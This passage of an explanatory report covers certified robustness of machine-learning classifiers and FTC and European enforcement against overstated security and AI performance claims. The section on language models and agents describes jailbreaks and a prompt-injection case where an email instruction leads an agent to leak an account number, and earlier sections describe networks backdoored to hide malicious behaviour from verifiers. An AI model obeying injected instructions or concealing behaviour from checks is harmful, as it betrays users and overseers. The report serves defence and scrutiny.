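Researchers are trying to reduce the computation that certification requires. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* reports speedups of up to 494 times on two small computers, a Raspberry Pi 4 and an Nvidia Jetson. *RRISE* (2026) trains a second model to estimate the radius in one pass instead of thousands of noisy runs. Even a close estimate is a certificate only if someone has proved a limit on its error.

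*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) proves a limit, but only on the average error. On ImageNet at a radius of 0.14, ordinary smoothing ran the model 2,000 times per image and certified 70.06% of images. The paper's "proxy certificate" used 51 runs, 50 of them to choose the label, and approved 56.11%. The buyer gets a weaker guarantee that, averaged over future inputs, at most 5% will be approved after an attack has changed the answer.

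If weapons make up 1% of the marketplace's uploads, the system could approve every disguised weapon and still meet that average guarantee. Zargarbashi and colleagues state that the guarantee doesn't apply to any particular input, class or group. It also requires the untampered inputs to resemble the examples used to set up the system. The method might suit a photo-sorting app, where errors matter about equally, but a weapons filter needs a guarantee specifically for weapons.

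### Version, preprocessing and arithmetic

A proof applies to one set of weights, the numbers a network learns in training. Retraining the classifier on new listings changes the weights, and so does rounding them to fit on a phone. After either change, the supplier needs to run the certification again.

Preprocessing can change what the radius means. The seller edits the uploaded file, but the certificate usually applies to changes in the 224-by-224 picture that the software makes from it. Also, if the software divides every colour value by 0.25 before passing it to the network, a radius of 1.16 measured after that step is 0.29 on the original scale.

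The arithmetic is harder to check. Most proofs treat numbers as exact, but computers round them, and the result can depend on the order of operations. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, give the example of 2^53 + 1 − 2^53. A computer that rounds down in a common number format gets 0 if it works from left to right, but 1 if it does the subtraction first.

Rounding errors can invalidate a smoothing certificate. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) describes a tiny classifier that uses rounding errors to recognise one specific input even after noise is added. The standard procedure certified a radius of 1.26, although the answer changed at a distance of about 0.8. The paper also shows how to build an image classifier with 100% certified accuracy at radius 3 on 1,000 known test pictures, even though each picture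 had an adversarial example within distance 1.

A dishonest supplier could combine such a classifier with an ordinary one, so that the product behaves normally except on the test set. Voráček and Hein compare this to the diesel scandal, in which carmakers' software detected emissions tests. They also offer a corrected procedure that needs almost no extra computation for images. On the ordinary classifiers they tried, it gave nearly the same certificates as the standard procedure, so rounding is mainly a worry when the supplier has a motive to cheat. A buyer can guard against this trick by choosing test photos the supplier has never seen.

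Certificates can also fail on models that nobody has modified. In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) found adversarial examples inside the certified radius in up to 15% of attempts on a network that reads handwritten digits. They measured the length of each change with ordinary software; a stricter measurement gave lower rates, though still above zero. Some of these examples lay inside the radius by a margin visible only in the thirteenth decimal place, which would hardly matter to a marketplace. But trimming the radius slightly is not a reliable fix, because the size of the error depends on the model and the data. Jin and colleagues could still attack some certificates after subtracting 0.1 from the radius, and they recommend interval arithmetic that rounds outwards at every step.

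Szász and colleagues hid malicious behaviour in networks so that it appeared only under a particular precision or order of operations. Every verifier they tested missed it. Running the verifier at higher precision doesn't help unless the product uses that precision too. The supplier may not have the information needed to check the network as the product runs it. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) notes that ONNX, a standard file format for exchanging networks, leaves out implementation details that this check needs.

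Programming bugs can do more damage than rounding errors. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, explain how the Lipschitz software described earlier issued false certificates for handwritten digits. They took an ordinary, fragile network and repeatedly halved the weights in one layer while doubling those in the next. This left the network's behaviour essentially unchanged, but a bug made the software calculate a far smaller Lipschitz constant. They then found adversarial examples at the supposedly safe distance for 8,682 of the 10,000 digits. Their replacement certifier has a machine-checked proof that the code does what the mathematics requires, though they acknowledge that some rounding issues remain.

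### Security theatre or partial protection

Cullen and colleagues base their charge of security theatre on the two theorems and on their prediction that words such as "guarantee" will persuade users they need no other defences. They also note that certificates are often too small to rule out changes that nobody can see, as with the listing photo.

Mangal and colleagues argue that partial protection is still worth having. They regard resistance to small pixel changes as a minimum requirement for security-critical uses. Cullen and colleagues answer that the marketing will undo the benefit, which is plausible, but they do not measure the effect.

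Which side is right depends on the use. The defenders of partial guarantees have the better case when the task is choosing between two classifiers. If one supplier proves 62% certified accuracy and another proves 40% on the same photos at the same radius, the first has proved a higher minimum accuracy. Certified accuracy is also a good way to check that an update hasn't made a model more fragile.

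Cullen and colleagues are right about screening uploads from strangers. The marketplace can't limit what the seller changes, so a certificate on an incoming photo is no reason to trust it. They suggest that the only reliable signal is a missing certificate, so the marketplace could sensibly send uncertified photos to a human reviewer.

Both sides describe an immature technology. Mangal and colleagues wrote in 2023 that certified defences were not widely adopted, and in 2025 Cullen and colleagues still rated research on certification at a low level of technological readiness. A vendor that claims to have a certified defence in production should be able to explain how it handled each of the four checks.

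### Language models and agents

Text has no pixels, so certificates for language models are usually based on the number of characters or words an attacker changes. Most of this work concerns jailbreaks, prompts written to make a model ignore its safety rules.

SmoothLLM, an early method, makes copies of a prompt with random character changes and combines the model's responses. Its certificate assumes that an attack always fails once a given number of characters has changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) reports that this assumption rarely holds, because the success rate of real attacks falls gradually as more characters change. The paper proposes a weaker certificate based on the probability that an attack still works after the changes, which it estimates from two known kinds of attack. This certificate is more realistic, but it loses much of the main advantage of a proof, because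 a new kind of attack may still work more often than the estimate.

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that divides a prompt into a fixed part and a part the attacker may edit, then combines the model's responses to many versions of the prompt with pieces removed. The certificate covers a limited number of edits to the editable part. On Llama-3, an open-weight model, the method cut the success rate of one family of attacks from 84.2% to 1.2%. Those percentages are test results, and the certificate doesn't extend them to other attacks. Rewording a harmful request entirely would probably exceed the permitted number of edits. The guarantee also applies only to the combined responses, so a chatbot that answers from a single run doesn't have it.

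Agents, language models that can use tools such as email and web browsers, are also vulnerable to prompt injection. An attacker hides instructions in a message or web page, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. Many defences that developers reported as strong have failed under adaptive testing.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) considers it unlikely that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with current kinds of language model. It recommends restricting agents so that the untrusted text they read cannot trigger any harmful action. The guarantee then comes from the system's design and doesn't depend on the model resisting the attacker.

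*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) labels every piece of data by source and proves, with machine-checked theorems, that information cannot flow where the labels forbid it. The proof covers the program that calls the model, so it largely avoids the gap between theory and product that affects image certificates. The labels still have to be right, and a user can still receive a bad answer that breaks no information-flow rule.

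Other certificates for agents cover less than the word "certificate" suggests. *PACE* (2026) certifies that certain data paths are closed and that an agent has authority for its actions, but only for the paths and effects that the system represents. *Certified Multi-Source Integrity for Structured Agent Actions* (2026) says that nobody has tested its defence against a fully adaptive attacker using a live model.

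*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what such a proof includes. In one example, Alice asks her agent to summarise an email. The agent has already looked up her account number, and the email contains an instruction to open a web address that includes that number. If the agent follows the instruction, the attacker who runs the website learns the number. A "fence" prevents this by withdrawing the web tool as soon as the agent reads the email.

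Dongol compares each agent with a hypothetical twin that follows the same plan but never obeys untrusted text. An agent is "relatively secure" if an attacker can learn nothing from it that the twin would not also reveal on some input. The main theorem shows that a fence makes any agent with a plan fixed in advance relatively secure, if the fence withdraws every tool an injected instruction could use and never restores one. The theorem also requires each injection to be a single tool call, made on a schedule that doesn't depend on the secrets. Dongol proved or refuted security for 25 small example agents, in about 31,600 lines of machine-checked mathematics.

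An agent that blocks every action counts as secure here, although it is useless. If the twin tells anyone who guesses a password whether the guess is right, an agent that an attacker can trick into sending the whole password also counts as relatively secure, because for any two passwords, some guess to the twin would tell them apart. Dongol points out this weakness and defines a stricter version.

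The proof also doesn't cover agents whose model chooses each step as it goes, or injections that cause harm without leaking anything, such as an email that makes the agent delete files. Its assumptions fail if the agent carries memory between sessions or uses a browser that the monitoring software doesn't control. A routine update that adds such memory could therefore make the proof inapplicable, even if the model and the fence stay the same.

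## How regulators read "secure"

A supplier that retrains its weapons classifier may leave "certified robust" on its website after the proof no longer applies. In the United States, whether that is unlawful depends mainly on what the words lead buyers to believe. The FTC set out its test in a 1983 letter to Congress, the *Policy Statement on Deception*, and has since brought deception cases over claims about the security of padlocks, video calls, dental software and cryptocurrency.

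### The test for deception

The FTC (1983) drew three elements of deception from earlier cases. A seller must have said, left out or done something likely to mislead. The FTC judges this from the viewpoint of a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances. The statement, omission or act must also be material, meaning it is likely to affect what the consumer buys or does. The FTC doesn't have to show that anyone was actually deceived.

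The FTC interprets an advertisement by its net impression, meaning what the whole advertisement conveys to a reasonable member of its audience. Suppose the supplier's web page shows a steel vault, the headline "Certified against attack" and a paragraph about randomized smoothing. Every sentence might be true, but a marketplace manager could still conclude from the page that nobody can get a knife past the filter.

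That message would be an implied claim. The wording of an express claim establishes its meaning, but the FTC has to work out what an implied claim means, either from the advertisement itself or from outside evidence such as a consumer survey. It might well need a survey for "certified robust", because few buyers have seen the phrase before. If reasonable buyers understand a claim in two ways and one is false, the seller is liable for the false one, which matters here because "certified" has many meanings.

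Sellers aren't responsible for every misreading of their claims. The FTC's example is a customer who believes that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. The FTC also generally ignores puffery, which is obvious exaggeration that ordinary consumers don't take seriously.

Whether the FTC considers a claim misleading can depend on its audience. The agency judges a drug advertisement aimed at doctors by what doctors know. By the same reasoning, a technical paper that gives machine-learning engineers a certified radius, its norm and the certified accuracy is unlikely to mislead them. Shop owners reading the same figures on a web page could find them almost meaningless and rely only on the headline.

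Fine print seldom corrects a misleading headline. If the supplier writes "No attacker can fool our filter" and adds an accurate footnote saying that it certified 62% of test photos at an ℓ2 radius of 1, many readers will never reach the footnote. The FTC also expects a disclosure to be understandable, and most shop owners don't know what an ℓ2 radius is. Explaining the limits later in a sales call may not help either, because a seller can break the law by making first contact through a deceptive claim, even if the buyer learns the truth before paying. Clear and prominent qualifications can work, but it is easier to write a headline that doesn't need them.

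Materiality is rarely hard to establish in security cases. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, and it treats safety and performance as important to buyers. It also presumes materiality when the seller knew, or should have known, that the claim was false.

### Nomad

Nomad, the cryptocurrency company whose settlement is described earlier, ran a "token bridge" that locked a customer's assets on one network and issued equivalent tokens on another. The bridge used smart contracts, which are programs that run automatically when certain conditions are met.

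The FTC's *In the Matter of Illusory Systems, Inc., Complaint* quotes advertisements that promised "high security" and called the company's technology "security-first". Nomad's social media account quoted its chief executive as saying "We're secure... period".

Nomad came close to a technical guarantee in one advertisement, which said that its design let any single honest "watcher" prevent fraud and keep customers' funds safe. Like a mathematical certificate, this promise depended on conditions, including that a watcher was working. An engineer later found that 36 watcher wallets were running low on funds and needed manual attention. They told management that the process should have been automated and that the problem was disappointing in a supposedly security-first company.

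On June 21, 2022, Nomad updated a smart contract for its crypto bridge in response to a security audit. Because of an entry already in the contract's setup table, the new code made the bridge accept any message it had not processed before, genuine or not, so anyone could withdraw other people's assets. Hackers started doing so on August 1, and as word of the method spread, the bridge received hundreds of nearly identical transactions. Within hours, the hackers had drained about $186 million.

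According to the FTC, Nomad had mostly tested "happy-path" scenarios. The company checked that its contracts accepted valid messages but not that they rejected certain invalid ones, although invalid messages were foreseeable.

Nomad was also slow to respond. It learned of the attack from a social media user, and its lead engineers at first debated whether the screenshots were fake. One engineer, who was on a plane, had to pass pieces of code to a colleague by chat. The bridge had no "kill switch", even though Nomad had used a marketing page to mock the "absurdity" of letting $100 million leave in one transaction without a circuit breaker. The company recovered about $37.5 million, but users lost more than $100 million.

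The executives' private remarks were very different from the advertising. When a bug in the bridge's website cost one user money, an employee suggested reimbursing the user, but the executives refused because other people would then make claims. The chief executive described the product as a free interface to a protocol that "may have bugs / issues", and the chief operating officer wrote that "there are no guarantees of safety". Months before the hack, an engineer warned the chief executive that poor testing had already let a serious vulnerability reach the live product.

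The FTC charged Nomad with unfair security practices and with deception. For the deception charge, it read the slogans as a claim, at least by implication, that Nomad "implemented secure software development practices". That reading is reasonable even though none of the quoted advertisements makes quite that claim, because a customer who hears that a financial service puts security first would expect it to test its code. It also meant that the FTC only had to compare Nomad's practices with those the slogans implied, without arguing about whether "secure" means that nobody can ever break in. No court has tested this reading, because Nomad settled.

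Apart from the ban on misrepresentations and the outside assessments, the proposed order in the FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* would require Nomad to:

- run a written security program that includes secure development and testing, staff training and monitoring for unusual activity
- build a way to pause any system that makes irreversible transfers, or swear under penalty of perjury that this is technically infeasible and explain why
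- have its chief executive certify compliance every year
- return the recovered assets to users.

The order would last ten years. Inside Privacy notes that the FTC's longstanding policy is twenty years, and that the agency also proposed ten for Illuminate Education, a software company that had lost students' data. Proposed terms can change before an order is final, and the FTC finalised a modified version of the Illuminate order in June 2026, according to MLex's *US FTC gives final nod to settlement with Illuminate over student data* (2026).

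### A model changed after certification

Nomad's failure began with an attempt to improve security, and an AI supplier could make the same mistake. Suppose an outside tester finds that rotated photos of knives get past the classifier. The supplier retrains the model on rotated photos, checks that it still recognises ordinary listings and ships it. That check covers only normal use, so it can't show whether the new model still resists small pixel changes. The old certificate and the tester's report apply only to the previous model, which customers no longer use.

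If the website still says "certified robust", the FTC could call that a false statement about the current model. It could also argue, as it did in Nomad, that the phrase implies a sensible process behind the product, such as repeating the certification after each update and testing attacks the proof doesn't cover. The second argument is less certain because the FTC had many other failings to rely on in Nomad, from missing staff to ignored warnings.

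The same approach offers careful suppliers some protection. A supplier has a good defence of its practices, even if an attacker eventually succeeds, when it recertifies every version, tests beyond the certified radius and can withdraw a bad update quickly. It loses that defence if it promised that no attack could succeed.

### Five other security claims

The FTC has challenged security claims by sellers who promised too much, misapplied a technical term, or lacked the practices their advertising implied.

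| Company | What it said | What made the claim false, according to the FTC | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tapplock (2020) | "unbreakable design"; "Bold. Sturdy. Secure." | Absolute promise | Security program and outside assessments for 20 years |
| Henry Schein (2016) | "new encryption capabilities" | Technical term misused | $250,000 payment and notices to customers |
| Zoom (2021) | "End-to-end encryption for all meetings" | Technical term misused | Security review of every update and outside assessments for 20 years |
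| D-Link (2017–2019) | "EASY TO SECURE"; "the best possible encryption" | Missing practices | Court dismissed three of six counts; the rest ended in a consent order |
| GoDaddy (2025) | Presented itself as a secure web host | Missing practices | Security program and outside assessments |

#### An absolute promise

Tapplock sold padlocks that opened with a fingerprint or a phone app. A researcher opened one within seconds by unscrewing the back panel, as the FTC recounts in its guidance for businesses. Other researchers could generate the keys to any nearby lock because Tapplock didn't encrypt the signal between lock and app. Owners also couldn't reliably revoke access they had shared.

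Calling a classifier "certified" without stating the threat model has the same weakness as calling a padlock "unbreakable" because its shackle resists bolt cutters, when a screwdriver can still open it. Both claims cover every attack, so one simple attack that the seller overlooked makes them false.

The FTC's allegations against Tapplock rested on vulnerabilities that a researcher had demonstrated, not on a data breach, as Rollins and Kadish point out in *FTC Settles with Company Over Alleged Deceptive Security Practices*. Adversarial examples are easy to demonstrate too, so an AI vendor shouldn't assume that regulators will wait for a real attack. In the FTC's announcement, an official also complained that Tapplock had "failed to even test" whether its claim was true. The final order, *In the Matter of Tapplock, Inc., Decision and Order*, requires vulnerability tests of the company's network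 every four months and a simulated attack at least once a year.

#### Technical terms

Henry Schein's brochures for Dentrix G5, its software for dental practices, said that the software encrypted patients' records and that encryption helped dentists comply with HIPAA, the US health privacy law. But the database's supplier had warned Schein in November 2010 that the database used a proprietary algorithm that nobody had tested publicly and that was weaker than standard encryption such as AES. This account comes from the FTC's *In the Matter of Henry Schein Practice Solutions, Inc., Complaint*.

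In June 2013 a US government security team described the method as a "weak obfuscation algorithm", and the database supplier agreed to rename it "Data Camouflage". Schein kept advertising encryption for another seven months.

The advertisements the FTC quoted never mentioned AES or said the encryption met an industry standard, but the FTC treated the word "encryption" in this setting as an implied claim of industry-standard protection. A vendor of "certified" AI faces a similar risk if its certificate comes from a private method that outside experts haven't checked. The comparison isn't exact, because dentists had official guidance recommending AES, while no single method is officially recommended for robustness certificates.

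The FTC also explained how the wrong word could hurt buyers. Dentists who believed their records were encrypted might skip other precautions, much as Cullen and colleagues fear users of certified models will. After a breach, the dentists might wrongly conclude that the law didn't require them to tell patients.

Zoom's claims were more specific. The FTC's *In the Matter of Zoom Video Communications, Inc., Complaint* alleges that, from at least 2016, Zoom said it offered end-to-end encryption for its meetings and showed users the message "Zoom is using an end to end encrypted connection" in its app. End-to-end encryption means that only the people in a conversation hold the keys needed to read it. The complaint alleges that Zoom's servers, some in China, held keys that would have let the company see meetings, except when customers hosted them on their own servers.

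In an April 2020 blog post, Zoom acknowledged a "discrepancy" between the commonly accepted definition of end-to-end encryption and its own use of the term, and said it had never meant to deceive customers. The FTC judges claims by how reasonable buyers would understand them, so that explanation doesn't meet its test. A vendor that privately defines "certified" as "passed our internal tests" would have the same problem.

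Zoom also advertised AES encryption with 256-bit keys but used 128-bit keys. The National Security Agency allows 128-bit keys for information classified as secret, though not top secret. The FTC still charged the company with deception because customers didn't get the level of encryption Zoom had advertised. A supplier that advertises a certified radius of 1 but ships a model certified only at 0.5 would be making the same kind of false claim, even if 0.5 is a respectable result.

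In July 2018 Zoom told Mac users that an update contained "Minor bug fixes". The update also installed a hidden program that bypassed a safeguard in Apple's Safari browser and stayed on the computer after users deleted Zoom. The FTC also alleged that leaving this out was deceptive. AI companies could sensibly read this charge as a warning against describing an update only as "performance improvements" when it also invalidates the product's robustness certificate.

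The FTC's *In the Matter of Zoom Video Communications, Inc., Decision and Order* prohibits Zoom from misrepresenting its security features or the material changes in any update, and requires Zoom's security staff to review new software before release.

#### Missing practices

D-Link, which sold routers and internet-connected cameras, promised "the best possible encryption" and the latest features to help prevent unauthorized access (WSGR Data Advisor, 2017). According to Kelley Drye's *FTC Files Lawsuit Against Taiwanese Manufacturer for Alleged Lax Security*, the FTC also challenged D-Link's published policy for responding to security problems, reading it as an implied claim that the company had taken reasonable steps to secure its products.

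The FTC alleged that D-Link had not taken those steps. According to JD Supra, the alleged failures included building login details permanently into the software and poorly protecting the private key that customers' devices relied on to recognise genuine updates. They also included not using free software, available since 2008, to protect app passwords.

Unlike the other companies here, D-Link fought the charges in court. Perkins Coie's *4 Takeaways from FTC v. D-Link Systems* (2017) describes the case as the FTC's first litigated action over the security of connected devices. In September 2017 a federal judge in California dismissed the charge of unfair practices. Perkins Coie concluded that the FTC would struggle to prove unfairness if it could show only a greater risk of exposure and no misuse of data.

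WilmerHale's *District Court Dismisses FTC’s “Unfairness” Claim Against Internet of Things Manufacturer* reports that the judge also dismissed two of the five deception charges because the FTC had not described them in enough detail. The judge let the other three proceed without deciding whether D-Link had deceived anyone. The Cause of Action Institute's *The D-Link Systems’ Consent Order Explained* describes the consent order that closed the case as good for both sides, but the institute is not neutral, since it had criticised the FTC's allegations.

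The ruling suggests that, before any attack occurs, an AI vendor may face more legal risk for exaggerating a model's robustness than for the model's weakness. An unfairness charge requires actual or likely substantial injury. For deception, the FTC treats injury and materiality as the same thing, so a claim meets the injury requirement if buyers would probably have chosen differently had they known the truth.

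GoDaddy's case was similar to Nomad's. In January 2025, the FTC alleged that the web-hosting company had promoted its security while failing to keep track of its equipment and software updates, monitor adequately for threats, or separate its shared hosting from less secure systems. Attackers got into customers' websites and data in several breaches between 2019 and 2022. The FTC finalized its order in May 2025.

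For an AI supplier, recording which model version each customer runs is closely equivalent to keeping track of equipment. Without that record, the supplier can't say which customers its certificate covers.

### Europe and the United Kingdom

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, adopted in 2005, sets a similar test for sales to consumers. A practice is unfair if it falls short of professional diligence and is likely to significantly distort the average consumer's economic decisions. The directive treats the average consumer as reasonably well informed, observant and cautious. An advertisement is misleading if its content or overall presentation is likely to deceive that consumer and lead them to make a decision they would not otherwise have made.

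The directive applies "even if the information is factually correct". A home-camera maker with a valid certificate could therefore still break the rules if its packaging led families to think nobody could fool the camera. Leaving out important information, or presenting it unclearly, can also be misleading. The directive doesn't cover the supplier's sale to the marketplace, since both are businesses, but a separate EU directive prohibits misleading advertising to business customers.

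The United Kingdom has comparable rules in the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. Since April 2025, the Competition and Markets Authority has been able to decide that a company has broken them and fine it up to 10% of worldwide turnover, without going to court.

Complaints about individual advertisements usually go to the Advertising Standards Authority, the industry's self-regulatory body, which can tell a company to withdraw an advertisement but cannot impose fines. In 2019 it upheld complaints about a television advertisement for NordVPN, a service that encrypts internet connections. The advertisement suggested that people using public wi-fi were exposing their personal details to thieves. The authority found this exaggerated, partly because most websites already encrypted the data. A robustness vendor could make the same mistake by telling buyers that any classifier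 without a certificate is defenceless.

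## What evidence an AI performance claim needs

The FTC's case against IntelliVision, a California company that sold facial recognition software for home security systems, is the closest the agency has come to judging a robustness claim. Owners could get into the system by showing it their face, and IntelliVision promised on its website that, because of its anti-spoofing feature, "the system cannot be fooled by a photo or video image".

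The FTC's *Complaint* alleged that IntelliVision's tests were not sufficient to support its "unqualified claim" and had not covered how the technology performed across demographic groups. It contains no example of anyone fooling the software. Under US advertising law, a company that never ran a necessary test can be in as much trouble as one whose product failed it.

### The reasonable-basis rule

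The FTC explained its substantiation rule in a policy statement attached to a 1984 decision. An advertiser that makes an objective claim about a product also implies that it has a reasonable basis for the claim, and buyers would trust the claim less if they knew the advertiser had none. The advertiser must therefore have its evidence before it publishes the claim. The rule goes back to a 1972 case involving the drug company Pfizer. As an early law review article, *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test*, points out, the FTC warned in that case that an unsupported claim breaks the law even if the product performs as advertised.

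The FTC weighs six factors, known as the Pfizer factors, to decide how much evidence is reasonable. They are applied below to the weapons classifier from the worked example, which gave correct and certified answers on 620 of 1,000 test photos at an ℓ2 radius of 1.

| Pfizer factor | A weapons filter advertised with "62% certified accuracy" |
|---|---|
| Type of claim | A precise figure that most buyers can't check |
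| Product | A safety filter |
| Consequences if the claim is false | Knives go on sale, and the marketplace may have dropped other checks |
| Benefits if the claim is true | Buyers can compare filters |
| Cost of getting the evidence | About four hours on one graphics card, at 14 seconds per photo, plus the cost of labelling the photos |
| Evidence that experts consider reasonable | A recognised method, with the norm, radius and test set stated |

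Most of these factors favour a demanding standard. A supplier would struggle to argue that four hours of computing was too much to ask before it advertised a safety product.

A stricter rule applies when an advertisement mentions evidence. A company that says "tests prove" or "studies show" must have at least the level of support it advertises. The same rule probably covers "certified". An engineer would take the word to mean that a proof exists, and a shop owner might think that a qualified outsider had checked the product. If both readings are reasonable, the supplier needs both kinds of support or a clearer word. The FTC hasn't brought a case about "certified robust", so this is an inference from the general rule.

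A supplier also needs its evidence before it makes the claim. If it publishes the 62% figure on Monday and finishes the certification run on Friday, it had no basis for the claim on Monday, even if the result is exactly 62%. The FTC might not bring a complaint, because it often considers one inappropriate when later evidence proves a claim true. But that is discretionary, and the FTC won't let a company create entirely new evidence to replace what was inadequate at the start.

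The evidence also has to match the exact claim. The supplier can say that it certified correct answers on 62% of its test photos, but the margin of error is three points, so it can't safely say "more than 60% of listings". It could make that claim if it got the same result on 2,500 photos, which would take about ten hours of computing.

### What the IntelliVision order requires

The FTC alleged that IntelliVision had made other claims that its evidence didn't support. The company said it had one of the highest accuracy rates on the market, but its algorithms did not rank among the top 100 in a US government test for one common error, the failure to match two images of the same person. It also said it had trained its software on millions of faces, but the FTC alleged that it had used images of about 100,000 people and generated variants of those images.

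The company settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and the FTC made the order final in January 2025 by a vote of 5–0. For 20 years, the FTC's *Decision and Order* bars IntelliVision from claiming anything about its software's accuracy, effectiveness, lack of bias or ability to detect spoofing without "competent and reliable testing" to support the claim. Such testing must meet three conditions:

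- it draws on the expertise of professionals in the relevant area
- qualified people conduct and evaluate it objectively
- experts in the profession generally accept that it yields accurate and reliable results.

The order doesn't require an outside laboratory, so a supplier's own engineers could meet a standard like this. Ordinary randomized smoothing would probably satisfy the last condition because researchers have used and examined it since 2019. A secret method, or a new approximation that few people have checked, would have more difficulty satisfying it, even if the mathematics were sound.

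IntelliVision must also document its tests in some detail. The order binds only IntelliVision, but its documentation list is easy to adapt for a certified classifier.

| What IntelliVision must record | The equivalent for the weapons filter |
|---|---|
| Dates and results of all tests | Every certification run, including those with lower scores |
| Method | Model version, noise level, number of copies, permitted error, norm and radius |
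| Source and number of images, and of different people in them | Where the photos came from and how many different items they show |
| Techniques used to modify the images | Cropping, resizing and artificial variants |
| Demographic information, where applicable | Separate results for knives, guns and harmless items |
| Information that qualifies or contradicts the results | Rotated or partly covered knives that got past the filter |

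Counting different people as well as images addresses the problem with the "millions of faces". If the supplier made its 1,000 test photos by cropping 100 listing photos ten ways each, the ten versions of a photo would tend to succeed or fail together. In the worst case, the test set would be no more informative than 100 photos, and the margin of error would be almost ten points instead of three.

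Separate results for each category matter even more. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 photos show weapons, and the supplier certifies correct answers on 20 of those and on 600 of the 900 photos of harmless items. The filter's overall certified accuracy is still 62%, but its certified accuracy on weapons is 20%. A marketplace that bought the filter to stop weapons would reasonably feel cheated if it had been told only the overall figure.

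The order also requires the company to keep contrary evidence, including customer complaints, for five years after it last makes a claim. Deleting the results of a bad test would itself violate such an order.

### Workado and the wrong test data

Workado sold a tool meant to tell whether a person or an AI had written a text. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), the company claimed more than 98% accuracy across all types of text from programs such as ChatGPT and Claude. The FTC alleged that the underlying model could classify only academic writing effectively, although Workado's customers submitted marketing content. The model was right about 53% of the time on non-academic AI-generated text.

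CyberScoop reports that Workado took the model from Hugging Face, the public library of AI models. The complaint, which Truth in Advertising's *2025 Deceptive Ad Trends* quotes, alleges that the model's training data consisted of abstracts of scholarly articles and that Workado hadn't trained or fine-tuned it. Many AI products use someone else's model, and sellers can't assume that the original developer's results will hold for their own customers.

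The FTC's order against Workado became final on August 28, 2025, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues* (2025). Workado may not make claims about how well its detection products work unless it has competent and reliable evidence that is sufficient in "quantity, quality, and timeliness". It must keep that evidence and email eligible customers about the settlement. The FTC's proposed terms also require Workado to describe the evidence on its product pages within a day of making a claim. Any vendor could publish such a description voluntarily, and it would help buyers more than most badges do.

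The same mismatch could easily affect certified accuracy, which depends on the photos the supplier chose. If they were well-lit pictures from a research dataset, the figure is weak evidence of performance on blurry phone photos of knives on a kitchen table. The supplier needs to test on a random sample of real listings from the kind of marketplace it is selling to. A supplier that still advertises 62% after replacing the model would have a problem with "timeliness".

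### Evolv and the results it left out

Evolv sells walk-through scanners that are meant to pick out weapons while ignoring phones and keys. More than 800 US schools had them when the FTC took action in November 2024. The agency alleged that Evolv had falsely claimed its scanners would detect all weapons, ignore harmless items and cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors. In October 2022 a scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife, which someone then used to stab a student. School officials raised the sensitivity setting, and the false alarm rate rose to 50%.

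Evolv had also advertised a report by the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security, which it called a "fully independent third party". The FTC alleged that Evolv had helped design the experiment and worked with the centre to remove negative information from the report. NBC Chicago reports that the public version had 25 pages. A 52-page version, which the technology firm IPVM obtained when someone released it by mistake, showed that the scanner detected only 58% of knives.

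A federal court in Massachusetts entered the Evolv settlement in December 2024, again without any admission. Under the order attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), Evolv's evidence must be sufficient in light of "the entire body of relevant and reliable evidence". The order accepts analyses and research as well as tests, so a mathematical proof would fit its wording better than the wording of the IntelliVision order. It also covers claims made through product names and pictures, so a vendor in the same position couldn't defend calling its filter "Unfoolable" by saying that this was only a name.

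The order gave some schools 60 days to cancel their contracts. It excluded schools that had first run a pilot of at least 30 days, bought 15 or more scanners, or bought and deployed more after using their first scanners for over 45 days, presumably because these schools had seen how the product performed or could protect their own interests.

Ferguson (2024), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, supported the complaint and the order in full but placed schools' right to cancel their contracts with Evolv "on the very edge" of the FTC's authority. The Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that the statute the FTC was using allows only orders about future conduct, not refunds. Commissioner Melissa Holyoak therefore thought that cancelling the contracts went too far. Ferguson replied that Evolv would only have to stop collecting future fees and would keep what schools had already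 paid. He has since become FTC chairman, so the agency's current leader is on record supporting a case about exaggerated AI performance.

A supplier can certify more knives by making the weapons filter more sensitive, but the filter will then block more hairbrushes, so the marketplace needs the certified accuracy and the false alarm rate from the same model at the same setting. The order's phrase about the entire body of evidence also means a supplier can't report only its best result. If five equally good test samples gave 55%, 57%, 58%, 60% and 62%, a supplier that published only the 62% would be doing roughly what the FTC accused Evolv of doing with its report.

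### accessiBe and the word "any"

accessiBe sold a software plug-in that, it claimed, could make any website comply with the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, a set of technical criteria that help people with disabilities use websites. The FTC alleged that the plug-in didn't achieve this for all its users' sites. It also alleged that accessiBe had presented paid-for or connected reviews as independent opinions. accessiBe agreed to pay $1 million.

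The FTC's final order, approved 3–0, bars accessiBe from claiming that its automated products can make any website compliant, or keep it compliant over time, unless it has evidence to support the claim. The first claim is false if there is even one website the products can't make compliant, and the second can become false months later when a customer changes its site.

The 62% figure would contradict a claim such as "protects any listing", because the supplier has no correct, certified answer for 380 of its own 1,000 test photos. Even 100% wouldn't support that claim, because the certificates cover only changes of less than 1 in the ℓ2 norm. If the supplier promises that its filter will make any marketplace compliant with a legal standard, it needs evidence about the standard and about the customers' systems, which certified accuracy doesn't provide.

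### Pieces Technologies and a rate nobody could interpret

State attorneys general can bring similar cases. Pieces Technologies, a Texas company, sold hospitals a generative AI product that summarises patients' conditions and treatment. Hallucinations are wrong or misleading outputs, and the company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one per 100,000. In a 2024 press release, the Texas Attorney General called the company's metrics "likely inaccurate".

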